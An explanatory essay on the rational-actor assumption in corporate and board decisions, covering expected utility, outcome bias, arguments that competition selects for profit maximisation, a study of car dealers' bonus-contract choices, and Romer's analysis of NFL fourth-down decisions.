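# The Rational-Actor Assumption in Corporate and Board Decisions

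## What it means to assume a rational decision-maker

The rational-actor assumption is that a decision-maker picks the option that best serves its aims, given its beliefs. Economists build most of their models of the firm on it. Investors, regulators and journalists rely on it less formally when they ask what a company stood to gain from a merger, a price cut or the dismissal of its chief executive. The decision-maker may be a manager, the chief executive or the board of directors, which has final authority over a company's largest decisions, including who runs it. Economists have argued about the assumption since at least the 1930s, partly because "rational" covers several different claims.

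### Options, beliefs and aims

A choice of this kind depends on the decision-maker's options, beliefs and aims. The options are the available actions. The beliefs concern whatever the decision-maker cannot control, and decision theorists write them as probabilities. The aims determine how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker can take it or leave it, does not know whether it will rain, and may end up dry but burdened, dry and free, or wet.

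Where the outcomes are sums of money, the simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The decision-maker multiplies each sum by its probability and adds up the results:

$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,x(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the decision-maker chooses option $A$, and $x(o)$ is the money that the outcome brings.

A hypothetical board can spend 100 on a plant that returns 200 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. The expected return is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 20 = 128, which is 28 more than the cost. A risk-neutral board, which cares only about the expected return, builds the plant.

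Most people are not risk-neutral about large sums. The encyclopedia entry recounts an example that Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738: a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, and a pauper may not, although the ticket has an expected value of 10,000 ducats for both. An extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Decision theorists therefore replace the money with a utility, a number that measures how strongly the decision-maker prefers an outcome:

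$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Suppose the utility of money to a company is the logarithm of its total wealth, so that each additional unit counts for less than the one before. A company with 1,000 in the bank still builds, because the gamble is worth about as much to it as a certain 1,024. A company whose whole wealth is the 100 that the plant would cost refuses, because the gamble is worth only about as much to it as a certain 80. Both boards choose rationally given the same plant and the same probabilities, so an outsider who sees only the refusal has no grounds yet for calling it a mistake.

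Expected utility is the standard theory of how to pursue given aims, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to it, including imprecise probabilities and goods that have no common measure. Both matter for boards, because directors may have no good reason to put the chance of success at 0.6 rather than 0.5, and they may have to weigh profit against safety or reputation.

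### A bad result is weak evidence of a bad decision

The risk-neutral board that builds the plant has made a good decision, even though it loses 80 four times in ten.

A single loss is weak evidence that a board is careless. Suppose a careless board approves plants with only a 0.4 chance of success. The expected return on such a plant is 92, so a risk-neutral board ought to refuse it. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the board is careless, seeing one plant lose money should raise that probability to 60 percent. Five losses out of five would raise it to about 88 percent, but few boards make five comparable decisions whose results anyone tracks.

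People tend to infer more about the quality of a decision from its outcome than the outcome justifies, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) told 692 participants about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8 percent of those who have it. Participants read that the man or his physician chose the operation, and then either that it succeeded or that it failed. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The participants already knew the odds, so the result gave them no further information about the quality of the choice. Even the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after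 a success.

That was a questionnaire about a single medical case, but something similar happens among professionals with a good deal at stake. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even though the two results are almost equally informative about how well a team is playing. *Replication* (2023) confirmed the pattern for changes to the starting line-up. Anyone who judges a board after a merger has failed can make the same error. A safer benchmark is the choice that a fully rational decision-maker with a stated aim and stated information would have made at the time.

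### Three assumptions of growing strength

The weakest version of the rational-actor assumption is that a decision-maker's choices are consistent with a single set of aims and beliefs. A board that prefers expansion to a dividend, and a dividend to repaying debt, should not prefer repaying debt to expansion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside whether the desires are appropriate and the beliefs reasonable. The aims need not be selfish either. A charity's board that closes the charity because it believes the work does harm can be consistent. But consistency alone rules out very little, because an analyst who is free to pick the aims afterwards can make almost any single decision look rational. The assumption can be tested only across several decisions, or where something like a charter fixes the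 aims in advance.

Economists normally assume more than this. In *Behavioral Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Richard Thaler (2016) lists the usual assumptions: people have unbiased beliefs, make the best possible choice however hard the problem, and act mainly out of self-interest. For a firm, self-interest becomes the claim that it maximises its profit or its value to its owners.

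Many firms could make consistent decisions without maximizing profit. ESSEC Knowledge's *Firms Maximize Profits*, an academic's short defence of the profit-maximization assumption, begins by admitting that many businesses give up profit to save jobs or protect the environment. It keeps the assumption as a simple way to represent conflicting interests in a model, and uses it to argue that a carbon price would restrain even the most selfish producer. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, lists a dozen other reasons why managers might stop short of maximum profit, including a taste for leisure, reluctance to cause resentment among colleagues, the pursuit of prestige, and compromises between executives who run different departments.

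A stronger assumption is that the firm also expects its rivals to be rational. Economists need something like it for markets with few sellers, where the value of a firm's move depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose one of four cement makers is considering a price change. If it raises its price, it expects the other three to hold theirs and take its customers. If it cuts its price, it expects them to follow, leaving it with few extra sales. Both moves look unprofitable, so it leaves its price unchanged. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin, 1997) recounts that economists proposed this argument in 1939 to explain why firms in the 1930s had let output fall rather than prices.

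An analyst who reasons this way has to be right about the firm's aims, its rivals' aims, and what each believes about the others. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decisions in organisations, thought the standard theory was weakest here. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), he allowed that economists might repair the theory for stable, competitive markets, but not for uncertainty and imperfect competition, where firms try to outguess one another. Boards make many of their decisions under those conditions.

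### Predicting, explaining and advising

People use the assumption for three purposes, and its success in one does not show that it will succeed in the others. An adviser uses it to work out what a board should do. This use does not depend on boards actually behaving rationally, just as a shopkeeper's mistakes in adding do not make arithmetic wrong. Thaler accepts the theory as an account of the best choice but objects when economists also use it to predict what people will actually do.

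How well the assumption predicts depends largely on whether the question is about one firm or many. Machlup, who defends profit maximisation, compares the theory to a model of motorists that supports the prediction that traffic will slow in fog, but not that any particular driver will. Similarly, he says, price theory can indicate how a rise in wages will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what price a particular corporation will charge. It gives only a "rebuttable" suggestion of how that corporation will respond to the wage rise. For industries with few firms, he accepts that economists may need to know a good deal more about the organisation and the people in it. The theory's record on whole markets is therefore of little help in predicting what one board will do next month.

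Explaining behaviour is harder still, because different ways of deciding can produce the same behaviour. Buyers generally purchase less of a good when its price rises, and economists long treated this as a sign that buyers maximise. Simon cites Gary Becker, a firm supporter of the standard theory, who showed that the same pattern would appear under many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, simply because a higher price changes what people can afford. Executive pay can also be explained in more than one way. The salaries of top executives rise with the logarithm of company size. Economists can derive this from profit maximisation if they make special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed, but it also follows if companies merely keep to a customary ratio between a manager's pay and that of the people one level down. Simon argued that researchers have to observe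 how people decide, and not only the results, to tell such explanations apart.

### A short history of the dispute

The modern debate began with the textbook proposition that a firm seeking the largest profit should expand output until marginal revenue (the extra income from one more unit) equals marginal cost (the extra cost of producing it). In 1939 the Oxford economists Hall and Hitch reported on how 38 firms set their prices. A high proportion estimated the average cost of a unit at some normal level of output and added a percentage for profit. Heflebower (1955) noted in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices* that this procedure would maximise profit only by accident. In 1946 Richard Lester of Princeton asked American companies how they responded when their labour costs rose relative to those of competitors. They mostly tried to become more efficient or to install labour-saving equipment.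 Cutting output and employment, the response that standard theory predicted, came last. Fritz Machlup answered that questionnaires mislead, that the evidence damaged only the simplest textbook model, and that a businessman need not calculate marginal quantities any more than a driver solves equations before overtaking a truck. By about 1955 most economists thought that marginalists such as Machlup had won, partly because Heflebower had shown that profit margins moved with demand. Mongin thinks they reached this verdict too easily, because Heflebower had a precise formula linking margins to demand but never tested it. Looking back after twenty years, Machlup himself called the contest a draw.

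Milton Friedman gave the defence its best-known form, as-if rationality: the claim that firms behave as though they maximised, whether or not they calculate. Simon proposed in 1955 that people satisfice, which means they search until an option is good enough and then stop. A common reply was that the resulting errors would be random and cancel out over many people. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky undermined that reply with experiments in which people erred in a predictable direction. They then proposed prospect theory, a rival description of how people choose under risk. Explaining Thaler's 2017 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) still called perfect rationality a "common and fruitful" simplification, but accepted that researchers had documented systematic departures from it.

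### Rival accounts of a puzzling decision

Suppose now that a large, wealthy company turns down the plant with the expected return of 128. The board may have had aims or information that outsiders lack, such as early word of a new tax, in which case the refusal was rational. There may be an agency problem, a conflict in which someone who decides on behalf of others has different interests from theirs. For example, a chief executive who would lose the job if the plant failed might talk the board out of a risk that the shareholders would gladly take. Bounded rationality is purposeful choice by people with limited information, time and power to calculate. It would explain the refusal if the company rejects every project that cannot repay its cost within two years and nobody worked out the expected return. Bias is an error that leans predictably in one direction. It would explain the refusal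 if the directors had recently watched another plant fail and overestimated the chance of a second failure. Or the fault may lie in how the group reached its decision. If three directors all want a plant, but each on a different site, they can vote down the sites one at a time and unintentionally end up with no plant.

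## Does competition force firms to behave rationally?

The usual reason for expecting firms to behave rationally, even if the people who run them often do not, is that competition removes the firms that choose badly. The argument runs:

1. Firms differ in how well they choose.
2. Firms that choose worse earn less.
3. Firms that earn less close down or fall to a takeover.
4. So the firms that survive behave as if they maximised profit.

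If competition forces firms to behave rationally, an outsider can predict what a company will do without knowing how its managers think, and surveys of managers like Richard Lester's in 1946 matter very little. Economists have defended three main versions of this argument, which do not all reach the same conclusion.

### Friedman, Alchian and Becker

Friedman set out his as-if defence in a 1953 essay. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he could measure every angle by eye and solve the equations for the paths of the balls. He doesn't actually do this, but the prediction works because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could get much the same result in some other way. Friedman thought the same was true of firms. Managers might act from habit or even at random, but a firm whose behaviour happened to bring in the largest returns would prosper and expand, while one that behaved less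 profitably would lose money until only outside funds could keep it going. He also pointed to the many applications in which the assumption's predictions had not failed, though he admitted that this record was very hard to document.

Friedman thought that economists should specify where the assumption holds. He compared it to the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, which predicts well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Sidney Winter, an economist who has worked on the selection argument since 1959, thinks the defence falls short here. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter 2016), he asks for a theory that would itself explain when profit maximisation is a reasonable working assumption.

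Three years before Friedman, Armen Alchian made a more modest argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that "maximise profit" cannot guide action when the future is uncertain, because each option offers a range of possible profits and the ranges overlap. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, by whatever means. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago by randomly chosen roads and only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of them chose wisely.

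Alchian used the same reasoning to answer surveys like Lester's. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully reports that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour, as the textbook predicts, even though no firm has changed how much it uses. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?*, a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, stresses that Alchian never claimed that firms act as if they maximise. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) use his argument against behavioural economics, since it lets economists make useful predictions about firms that cannot maximise. Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting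 firms to converge on the action that perfect foresight would have recommended.

Becker's 1962 argument about buyers needs only a limited budget, not rationality or survival. Suppose a shopper has 100 to spend and divides it at random between onions and everything else. On average, the shopper spends 50 on onions, so doubling their price from 1 to 2 cuts the number bought from 50 to 25. As Cosma Shalizi explains in *Of Microfoundations* (2018), Becker treated sellers differently. Producers cannot run at a loss forever, and a higher price lets more methods of production break even, so supply tends to rise with price whatever the producers are thinking.

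The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker's argument still relied on rationality. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts Kirzner's objection that Becker's shoppers respond to prices set by firms, and that Becker still assumed the firms set them rationally. Shalizi objects instead that Becker's result, though meant to protect the standard theory, gives no reason to assume that people maximise.

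Friedman's conclusion applies to individual firms, Alchian's to the mix of firms in an industry, and Becker's to the total amounts that people buy and sell. Alchian says explicitly that no particular firm need change its behaviour. Only Friedman's version helps explain why one company's board turned down a profitable plant, but it also requires the strongest premises.

### Selection needs habits that last

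Firms differ. In *Muddles and Models of Management*, Winter describes a rapidly growing body of statistical research on these differences, which economists still treat as a puzzle.

His main objection to Friedman, which dates back to his 1964 doctoral thesis, is that the market rewards a firm for what it did, not for how it decided. Suppose a firm tosses a coin each year to choose between two suppliers, and this year it picks the cheaper one. It earns more and expands, but it still decides by coin toss and may well pick the more expensive supplier next year. Competition can spread good choices only if firms keep applying the same rules.

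Winter notes that large businesses make day-to-day decisions about prices and output mostly through standard operating procedures, with little or no calculation of the best alternative. In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Winter argued that which rules are more profitable can change with market conditions. For example, a company that always builds capacity early will do well in a boom and badly in the slump that follows.

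Boards make many of their largest decisions too rarely for this process to help. A board might choose a chief executive twice in a decade and approve a major merger once. It will not apply any decision rule often enough for profits to show whether the rule is good.

Firms that choose worse earn less on average, almost by definition, but luck can hide the difference for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore poor evidence that its directors choose well, unless one also knows how many similar companies started with it and what risks they took. Alchian added that greater uncertainty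 makes profits more likely to go to the "venturesome and lucky" than to the careful.

### Weak firms can last for decades

Selection can also be very slow. Suppose that firms that maximise profit own 10 percent of an industry's capital and grow by 5 percent a year through reinvestment, while the other firms grow by 3 percent. If $M_t$ and $N_t$ are the capital of the two groups after $t$ years, then

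$$\frac{M_t}{N_t} = \frac{M_0}{N_0}\left(\frac{1.05}{1.03}\right)^t$$

The maximisers start with one ninth as much capital as the other firms and need about 114 years to catch up. No firm goes bankrupt in the meantime, because both groups make money. Even if the maximisers grew by 10 percent a year, they would need 33 years, and few markets or management teams stay the same for that long.

A takeover could work much faster. A buyer who can run a company better can afford to pay more than it is worth under its present managers. But the buyer has to recognise that the company is badly run and then raise the money. Blume and Easley (2007) make a similar point about finance in general in their survey of the theory, *Market Competition and Selection*. If all investors had correct expectations and could trade a claim on every possible event, they would never fund a firm that failed to maximise.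 If some investors are mistaken, they may fund such a firm, and its survival then depends on whether those investors survive. In some industries both threats are weak. For example, an American football team that picks its players badly loses games but stays in the league.

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and four co-authors ran an experiment with 17 Indian textile firms to find out whether badly managed companies were missing out on profit, and if so why. Consultants gave randomly chosen plants several months of free help with 38 management practices, such as recording quality defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stocks. Plants in the control group received only a short diagnosis. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, and the researchers estimated that profit rose by about $300,000 a year per plant. Within three years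 the treated firms had also opened more plants.

The firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. The owners had never heard of some of them and doubted that others would raise profits. Some saw no need to record defects because their quality was as good as that of other local firms, which were managed just as badly. Competition had also failed to drive out the worst firms, because the better ones could not easily expand. Owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with a senior job, so a firm's size depended more on how many male relatives the owner had than on how well it was managed.

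Seventeen firms in one Indian industry cannot show how common such waste is elsewhere, and American or German firms probably face stiffer competition. But the experiment shows that large, established companies can forgo substantial profit for years without being driven out of business. The owners acted consistently with their own beliefs, because they thought the practices would be unprofitable, and competition had not led them to change their minds.

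### The best available firm

Even if weak firms disappear quickly, the survivors are only the best of the firms that existed. Alchian compares competition to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. For example, if every supermarket chain charges the same price in rich and poor districts, none of them loses ground to the others by doing so. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that active competition would eventually leave only firms that had come close to the best possible position, by skill or by luck, but that requires some firm to have found the position.

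Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to maximum profit. A firm that accepts only immediate improvements can miss the highest profit, because reaching it may first require a period of lower profit. Firms also have trouble telling whether a trial has succeeded, because conditions change before they can compare its result with that of another trial. He expected firms to copy successful rivals instead, which would explain why so many use a conventional markup or spend a "proper" amount on advertising.

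Survival and profit can call for different behaviour. Blume and Easley cite a 1999 paper by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about a firm whose owners want to maximise the expected value of their dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Their best policy is to withdraw money whenever the firm's reserves exceed a certain level. But a firm with a ceiling on its reserves will eventually meet a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it. A firm that kept the extra cash would last longer but serve its owners worse, so if the market selects for survival, it does not select for maximum expected profit.

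Nelson and Winter built a model with fixed prices and a technology open to all firms, in which profit maximisers reinvest the most and eventually dominate. In reality, expanding firms change the prices that everyone faces, and so change which firms are profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that when a model allows for this, the industry may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Collins, in *Nelson and Winter’s An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, recounts that Nelson and Winter also found that selection did not produce the outcome orthodox theory predicts. Selection may still favour maximisers in some circumstances, and Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, credits Winter with trying to identify them. Winter himself concludes that Friedman's conclusion is sensitive to several assumptions that Friedman did not mention.

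Blume and Easley have worked out the conditions most fully for investors. They find that financial markets shift wealth towards people whose beliefs are correct if traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible event. Suppose one trader correctly believes that a coin is fair and another thinks it lands heads 55 percent of the time. Each gives up wealth in the sequences of tosses he considers unlikely in return for more in those he considers likely. Over a long series, the second trader will have bet too heavily on sequences that do not occur, and his wealth passes to the first.

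When each event is independent of the last, a trader's long-run survival depends on an index:

$$\kappa_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s p_s \log\frac{p_s}{q_{i,s}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the weight that trader $i$ gives to consumption next period relative to this one, $p_s$ is the true probability of event $s$, and $q_{i,s}$ is the probability that the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for a trader with correct beliefs and positive for anyone else. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market lose their share of the wealth in the long run, regardless of their risk aversion.

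Patience affects which traders end up with the wealth. If two traders both have a discount factor $\beta$ of 0.95, the one with correct beliefs ends up with nearly everything. If the mistaken trader has a $\beta$ of 0.96, his survival index is −0.046, against −0.051 for the other trader, and he ends up with nearly everything because he saves more. In incomplete markets, traders with mistaken beliefs can win even when everyone is equally patient. Optimists may push the price of an asset so high that rational traders choose to spend more now and save less, so the rational traders' wealth dwindles.

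Companies operate under conditions very different from these. Nobody can buy a claim on each possible outcome of a particular merger, and shareholders differ widely in how long they will wait. The theory therefore gives little assurance that money will shift away from boards with mistaken beliefs.

### A test on American car dealers

Few researchers have measured how much competition actually improves firms' decisions. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, did so with data on 4,170 dealers who sold one manufacturer's vehicles in the United States between 2017 and 2019. At the start of each year the manufacturer offered every dealer two bonus contracts. The high-bonus contract cost $40,000 a year to join and the low-bonus contract $20,000, and a dealer could also decline both. The bonus per vehicle depended on how a month's sales compared with those of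 the same month a year earlier. In 2017 the main schedule was:

| Sales as a share of the same month last year | High-bonus contract, per vehicle | Low-bonus contract, per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95% | $0 | $0 |
| 95% to 100% | $100 | $50 |
| 100% to 106% | $200 | $150 |
| 106% to 120% | $500 | $350 |
| Above 120% | $600 | $400 |

The bonus applied to every vehicle sold that month. If a dealer sells 240 vehicles a year, spread evenly across the months, and sales are 3 percent above last year's, the high-bonus contract brings in $48,000 and leaves $8,000 after the fee, while the low-bonus contract leaves $16,000. If sales are up 10 percent, the high-bonus contract leaves $80,000 and the low-bonus one $64,000. A small dealer therefore had to forecast sales to choose well, while a large one could usually take the high-bonus contract without much thought.

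Of the 4,170 dealers, 2,482 joined in at least one year, which gave the researchers 6,855 yearly choices to examine. For each choice, they used the dealer's actual sales to calculate what the alternatives would have paid. In 20 percent of cases, another option would have earned the dealer more, by an average of $18,453. Most of these choices were too cautious. In 11.9 percent of all cases, the dealer picked the low-bonus contract but would have earned more with the high-bonus one. In another 7.3 percent, the dealer would have earned more by not joining, and in 0.9 percent, by choosing the low-bonus contract instead of the high-bonus one.

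This measure judges choices by their results, so even a perfectly rational dealer who made a sensible forecast counts as mistaken after a bad year. To see whether bad luck could explain all the errors, Huffman and colleagues worked out what sales each dealer would have had to expect to justify the choice. Among dealers who chose the low-bonus contract and lost between $50,000 and $60,000 by it, the typical dealer would have been right only if sales had fallen by more than 27 percent, which happened in 4.8 percent of dealer-years. For losses of $10,000 to $20,000, the required fall was at least 14 percent, and sales fell by more than that in 21.5 percent of dealer-years. The large errors are therefore hard to explain as the result of reasonable forecasts, but many of the small ones may have been reasonable choices at the time. A dealer could also have known something that the data do not record,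 such as a local factory's plans to close.

Risk aversion is another possible defence of the cautious dealers. In 2018 and 2019 the high-bonus contract had exactly twice the bonuses and twice the fee, so it produced twice the profit or twice the loss. The low-bonus contract could therefore never be the best choice in hindsight, which partly explains why so many of the errors look cautious. But it was the smaller gamble when dealers had to choose. Suppose a dealer expected the low-bonus contract to either earn $60,000 or lose $20,000, with equal probability, and the high-bonus contract to earn $120,000 or lose $40,000. A risk-neutral dealer would take the high-bonus contract because its expected profit is $40,000, compared with $20,000 for the other. A dealer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would prefer the low-bonus contract only if their total wealth was below $90,000, and most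 car dealerships are surely worth more than that. Ordinary risk aversion may explain some close calls by small dealers, but it is a poor explanation for giving up $50,000 to avoid an additional loss of at most $20,000.

Comparing markets is more informative than the overall error rate, because bad luck should affect dealers in competitive and uncompetitive markets alike. Huffman and colleagues measured competition by how much a few rival dealers dominated local sales. They estimate an error rate of 16 percent under perfect competition and 34 percent under monopoly. Few dealers are near either extreme, so these figures are extrapolated from a fitted line. Across eight versions of the estimate, the rate ranges from 6 to 18 percent under perfect competition and from 28 to 34 percent under monopoly. In the most competitive quarter of the data, dealers still chose wrongly 17 percent of the time,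 at an average cost of $18,231.

Competitive markets might simply attract better managers, so the researchers also followed the same dealers as nearby rivals opened, closed or merged. Error rates again rose when competition weakened, although only two of the four estimates were statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers found no sign in this comparison that sales were easier to forecast where competition was stronger, but they could not rule out that a dealer's appetite for risk also changes with competition.

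Huffman and colleagues found little sign that competition lowers the error rate in the way Friedman's argument implies, by removing dealers who choose badly. When they dropped the 461 dealers who left the market during the three years, the estimated effect of competition hardly changed, and dealers in competitive markets were no more likely to leave. The improvement came mainly from dealers who stayed and chose better. However, three years is a short time for selection to work, and every dealer in the main sample was already in business when the study began, so some of the worst may have failed earlier. New dealers chose wrongly 33 percent of the time, which could mean either that dealers learn or that careless ones leave the market.

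Huffman and colleagues think inattention is the most likely cause of the errors and that a strong rival makes dealers more attentive. Larger sums seem to have the same effect. Dealers who stood to gain $100,000 or more from the high-bonus contract rarely failed to choose it, though football teams and some electricity generators make costly errors with far more at stake. Some dealers may have had other reasons for their choice. The researchers had heard of dealers who felt the manufacturer was pressing them to take the high-bonus contract, because it marked them as ambitious. A dealer who gave up profit for the manufacturer's goodwill would appear in the data to have made a mistake.

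## Do high stakes, practice and expertise remove mistakes?

The second main argument for assuming that firms behave rationally is that, even if competition leaves badly run firms in business, the people who run them may learn from their mistakes. An expert who makes the same decision repeatedly, with good pay and clear results, should learn to make it well, and an employer can replace one who doesn't. If this argument is right, beginners and people facing new problems may still make mistakes, but professionals should not make large and lasting ones in their daily work.

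To test whether high stakes, practice and expertise remove mistakes, a researcher needs a decision that experts make often and that an outsider can compare with the benchmark. Few business decisions qualify, because companies have several aims and keep their reasoning private. The economist David Romer found one in American football. In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005), he argued that a team's choices during a game affect its profits almost entirely through its chance of winning. Head coaches in the National Football League (NFL) earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of them left their jobs each year. They faced the decision he studied several times in a game, and anyone could look up what other coaches had done.

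### The choice on fourth down

An American football field is 100 yards long, and each team tries to move the ball across the goal line at its opponent's end. The team with the ball has four attempts, or downs, to advance 10 yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more, starting with a new first down. If it fails, the opponent takes over where the last play ended. Crossing the goal line is a touchdown, which is worth six points and a chance at one more, which teams almost always make. After a touchdown or a field goal, the scoring team kicks the ball to its opponent.

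On fourth down, a team can "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, or it can punt, kicking the ball far downfield so that the opponent starts from a worse position. A team close enough to the goalposts can also try to kick a field goal for three points.

### The value of each position

Comparing these options requires a value for field position as well as for points. Romer defined the value of a situation as the number of points by which an average team would go on to outscore an equal opponent from there. If $V_i$ is the value of situation $i$, then

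$$V_i = E\left[P + B\,V_{\text{next}}\right]$$

$P$ is the team's net score before the next first down or kickoff, and $V_{\text{next}}$ is the value of that situation to the team that then has the ball. $B$ is 1 if that is the same team and −1 if it is the opponent.

Every value depends on other values, so Romer had to estimate them all together. His method gives the same answer as starting with a value of zero for every situation, averaging what happened next in real games, putting the averages back into the equation, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. He used 11,112 situations from the first quarters of 732 games, played between 1998 and 2000. Early in a game, the score and the clock have little influence on what a team should do. After smoothing the estimates along the field, he found:

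| Where the team has a first down | Approximate value in points |
|---|---|
| Its own 1-yard line | −1.6 |
| Its own 15-yard line | 0 |
| Its own 27-yard line | 0.6 |
| The opponent's 41-yard line | 2.4 |
| The opponent's 1-yard line | 5.55 |

Romer valued kicks by looking at what followed 2,560 of them. Teams went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to value that choice the same way, so he used 4,733 third-down plays and worked out what each result would have been worth on fourth down. Away from the opponent's goal line, teams succeeded on 64 percent of third-down plays with one yard to gain and 44 percent with five yards to gain.

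### Two yards from the goal line

Suppose a team faces fourth down two yards from its opponent's goal line. A field goal from there is almost certain. It brings three points, but the team must then kick off, which costs it 0.6, so the field goal is worth 2.4. A touchdown is worth 6.4 after the same deduction. A team that goes for it has about a 45 percent chance of scoring. If it fails, the opponent has to start two yards from its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that has just failed. The value of going for it is therefore

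$$0.45 \times 6.4 + 0.55 \times 1.5 \approx 3.7$$

Going for it and kicking would be equally good if the chance of a touchdown were 18 percent. Going for it would still be the better choice even if Romer's estimate were twice the true chance. The extra 1.3 points from going for it raise the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for a single play. Coaches in his sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

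Coaches were similarly cautious over the rest of the field. They kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where Romer estimated that going for it was better, and went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where he estimated that kicking was better.

The total loss was small, because few plays in a game involve this choice. Romer estimated that better decisions would raise a team's chance of winning a game by about 2.1 percentage points, or roughly one extra win every three seasons. He accepted that he might have found an isolated mistake by teams that did most other things well. Still, if the learning argument is right, coaches should have corrected a mistake as plain as the one at the 2-yard line.

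### Why did the coaches kick?

Coaches know things that averages leave out, such as the weather and the strength of the opposing defence. This could explain why a coach sometimes kicks when the averages favour going for it, but coaches nearly always kicked. In their own half of the field, they went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs where Romer's estimates favoured it. If they had been picking out the few good opportunities, their attempts should have succeeded unusually often. Romer checked 1,338 attempts from all four quarters, and their average result matched the prediction from third-down plays.

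Third downs may nevertheless be a poor guide to how teams would do if they routinely went for it. *Estimating the Value of "Going For It" (When No One Does)* (Adams, 2006) models the attacking and defending teams as each choosing a play in anticipation of the other's choice. Because failure is worse on fourth down, both sides choose differently, which lowers the estimated success rates. With three yards to gain on its own 20-yard line, a team should go for it according to Romer's estimates but kick according to Adams's. However, Adams also estimated success rates from actual fourth downs and from a football video game, and both sets of results broadly agreed with Romer's. The objection is also weakest near the goal line, where the attackers want a touchdown on third down as much as on fourth.

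Risk aversion about points cannot explain much, because points matter only for winning. Romer estimated that three extra points early in a game raise the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and that seven raise it by 16.2, so each point of a touchdown is worth slightly more than each point of a field goal. Teams were also cautious when they were behind and had reason to take risks. In 3,065 such cases, his estimates favoured going for it 1,147 times, but teams did so only 596 times.

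Coaches, owners or fans may instead dislike watching the chance of winning fall. A team with one yard to gain between its opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines has a 51 percent chance of winning the game if it punts. If it tries for the first down, that chance rises to 57 percent after a success and falls to 47 percent after a failure, for an average of 53.3 percent. Someone who is indifferent between these options must weigh a fall in the chance of winning about three times as heavily as an equal rise.

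A coach may also care more about keeping his job than about winning the next game. Fans and owners blame him for a failed fourth-down attempt but hardly notice a punt, so punting may be best for him even if it hurts the team's chances of winning. *What was lost?* (Yam and Lopez, 2019) cites evidence from college football that coaches became more cautious on fourth down as they became more likely to be fired. If this is the explanation, the coach is behaving rationally, but the owner has an agency problem. An owner who punishes a coach for a sensible gamble that failed is probably also making a mistake, either because he misunderstands the odds or because he judges the decision by its result, which is outcome bias.

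Finally, coaches may have been wrong about the odds. Romer notes that many skills matter more than statistics in running a football team, and that a coach who relies on intuition may be cautious on fourth down because caution serves him well elsewhere. A coach may also remember failed attempts more vividly than successful ones.

Romer suggested a way to tell whether coaches kick because people in football dislike the gamble or because they are making a mistake. If it is a mistake, more data, faster computers and formal analysis would gradually move coaches towards the choices that win games, whereas if people dislike the gamble, coaches would go on kicking.

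### How reliable are the estimates?

Analysts today usually estimate the chance of winning directly, using models fitted to past games. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, think these analysts are much too confident. The paper's data include 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one final result. To measure the uncertainty, Brill et al. resampled the games to make 101 alternative datasets, refitted the model to each, and counted how many versions recommended the same choice.

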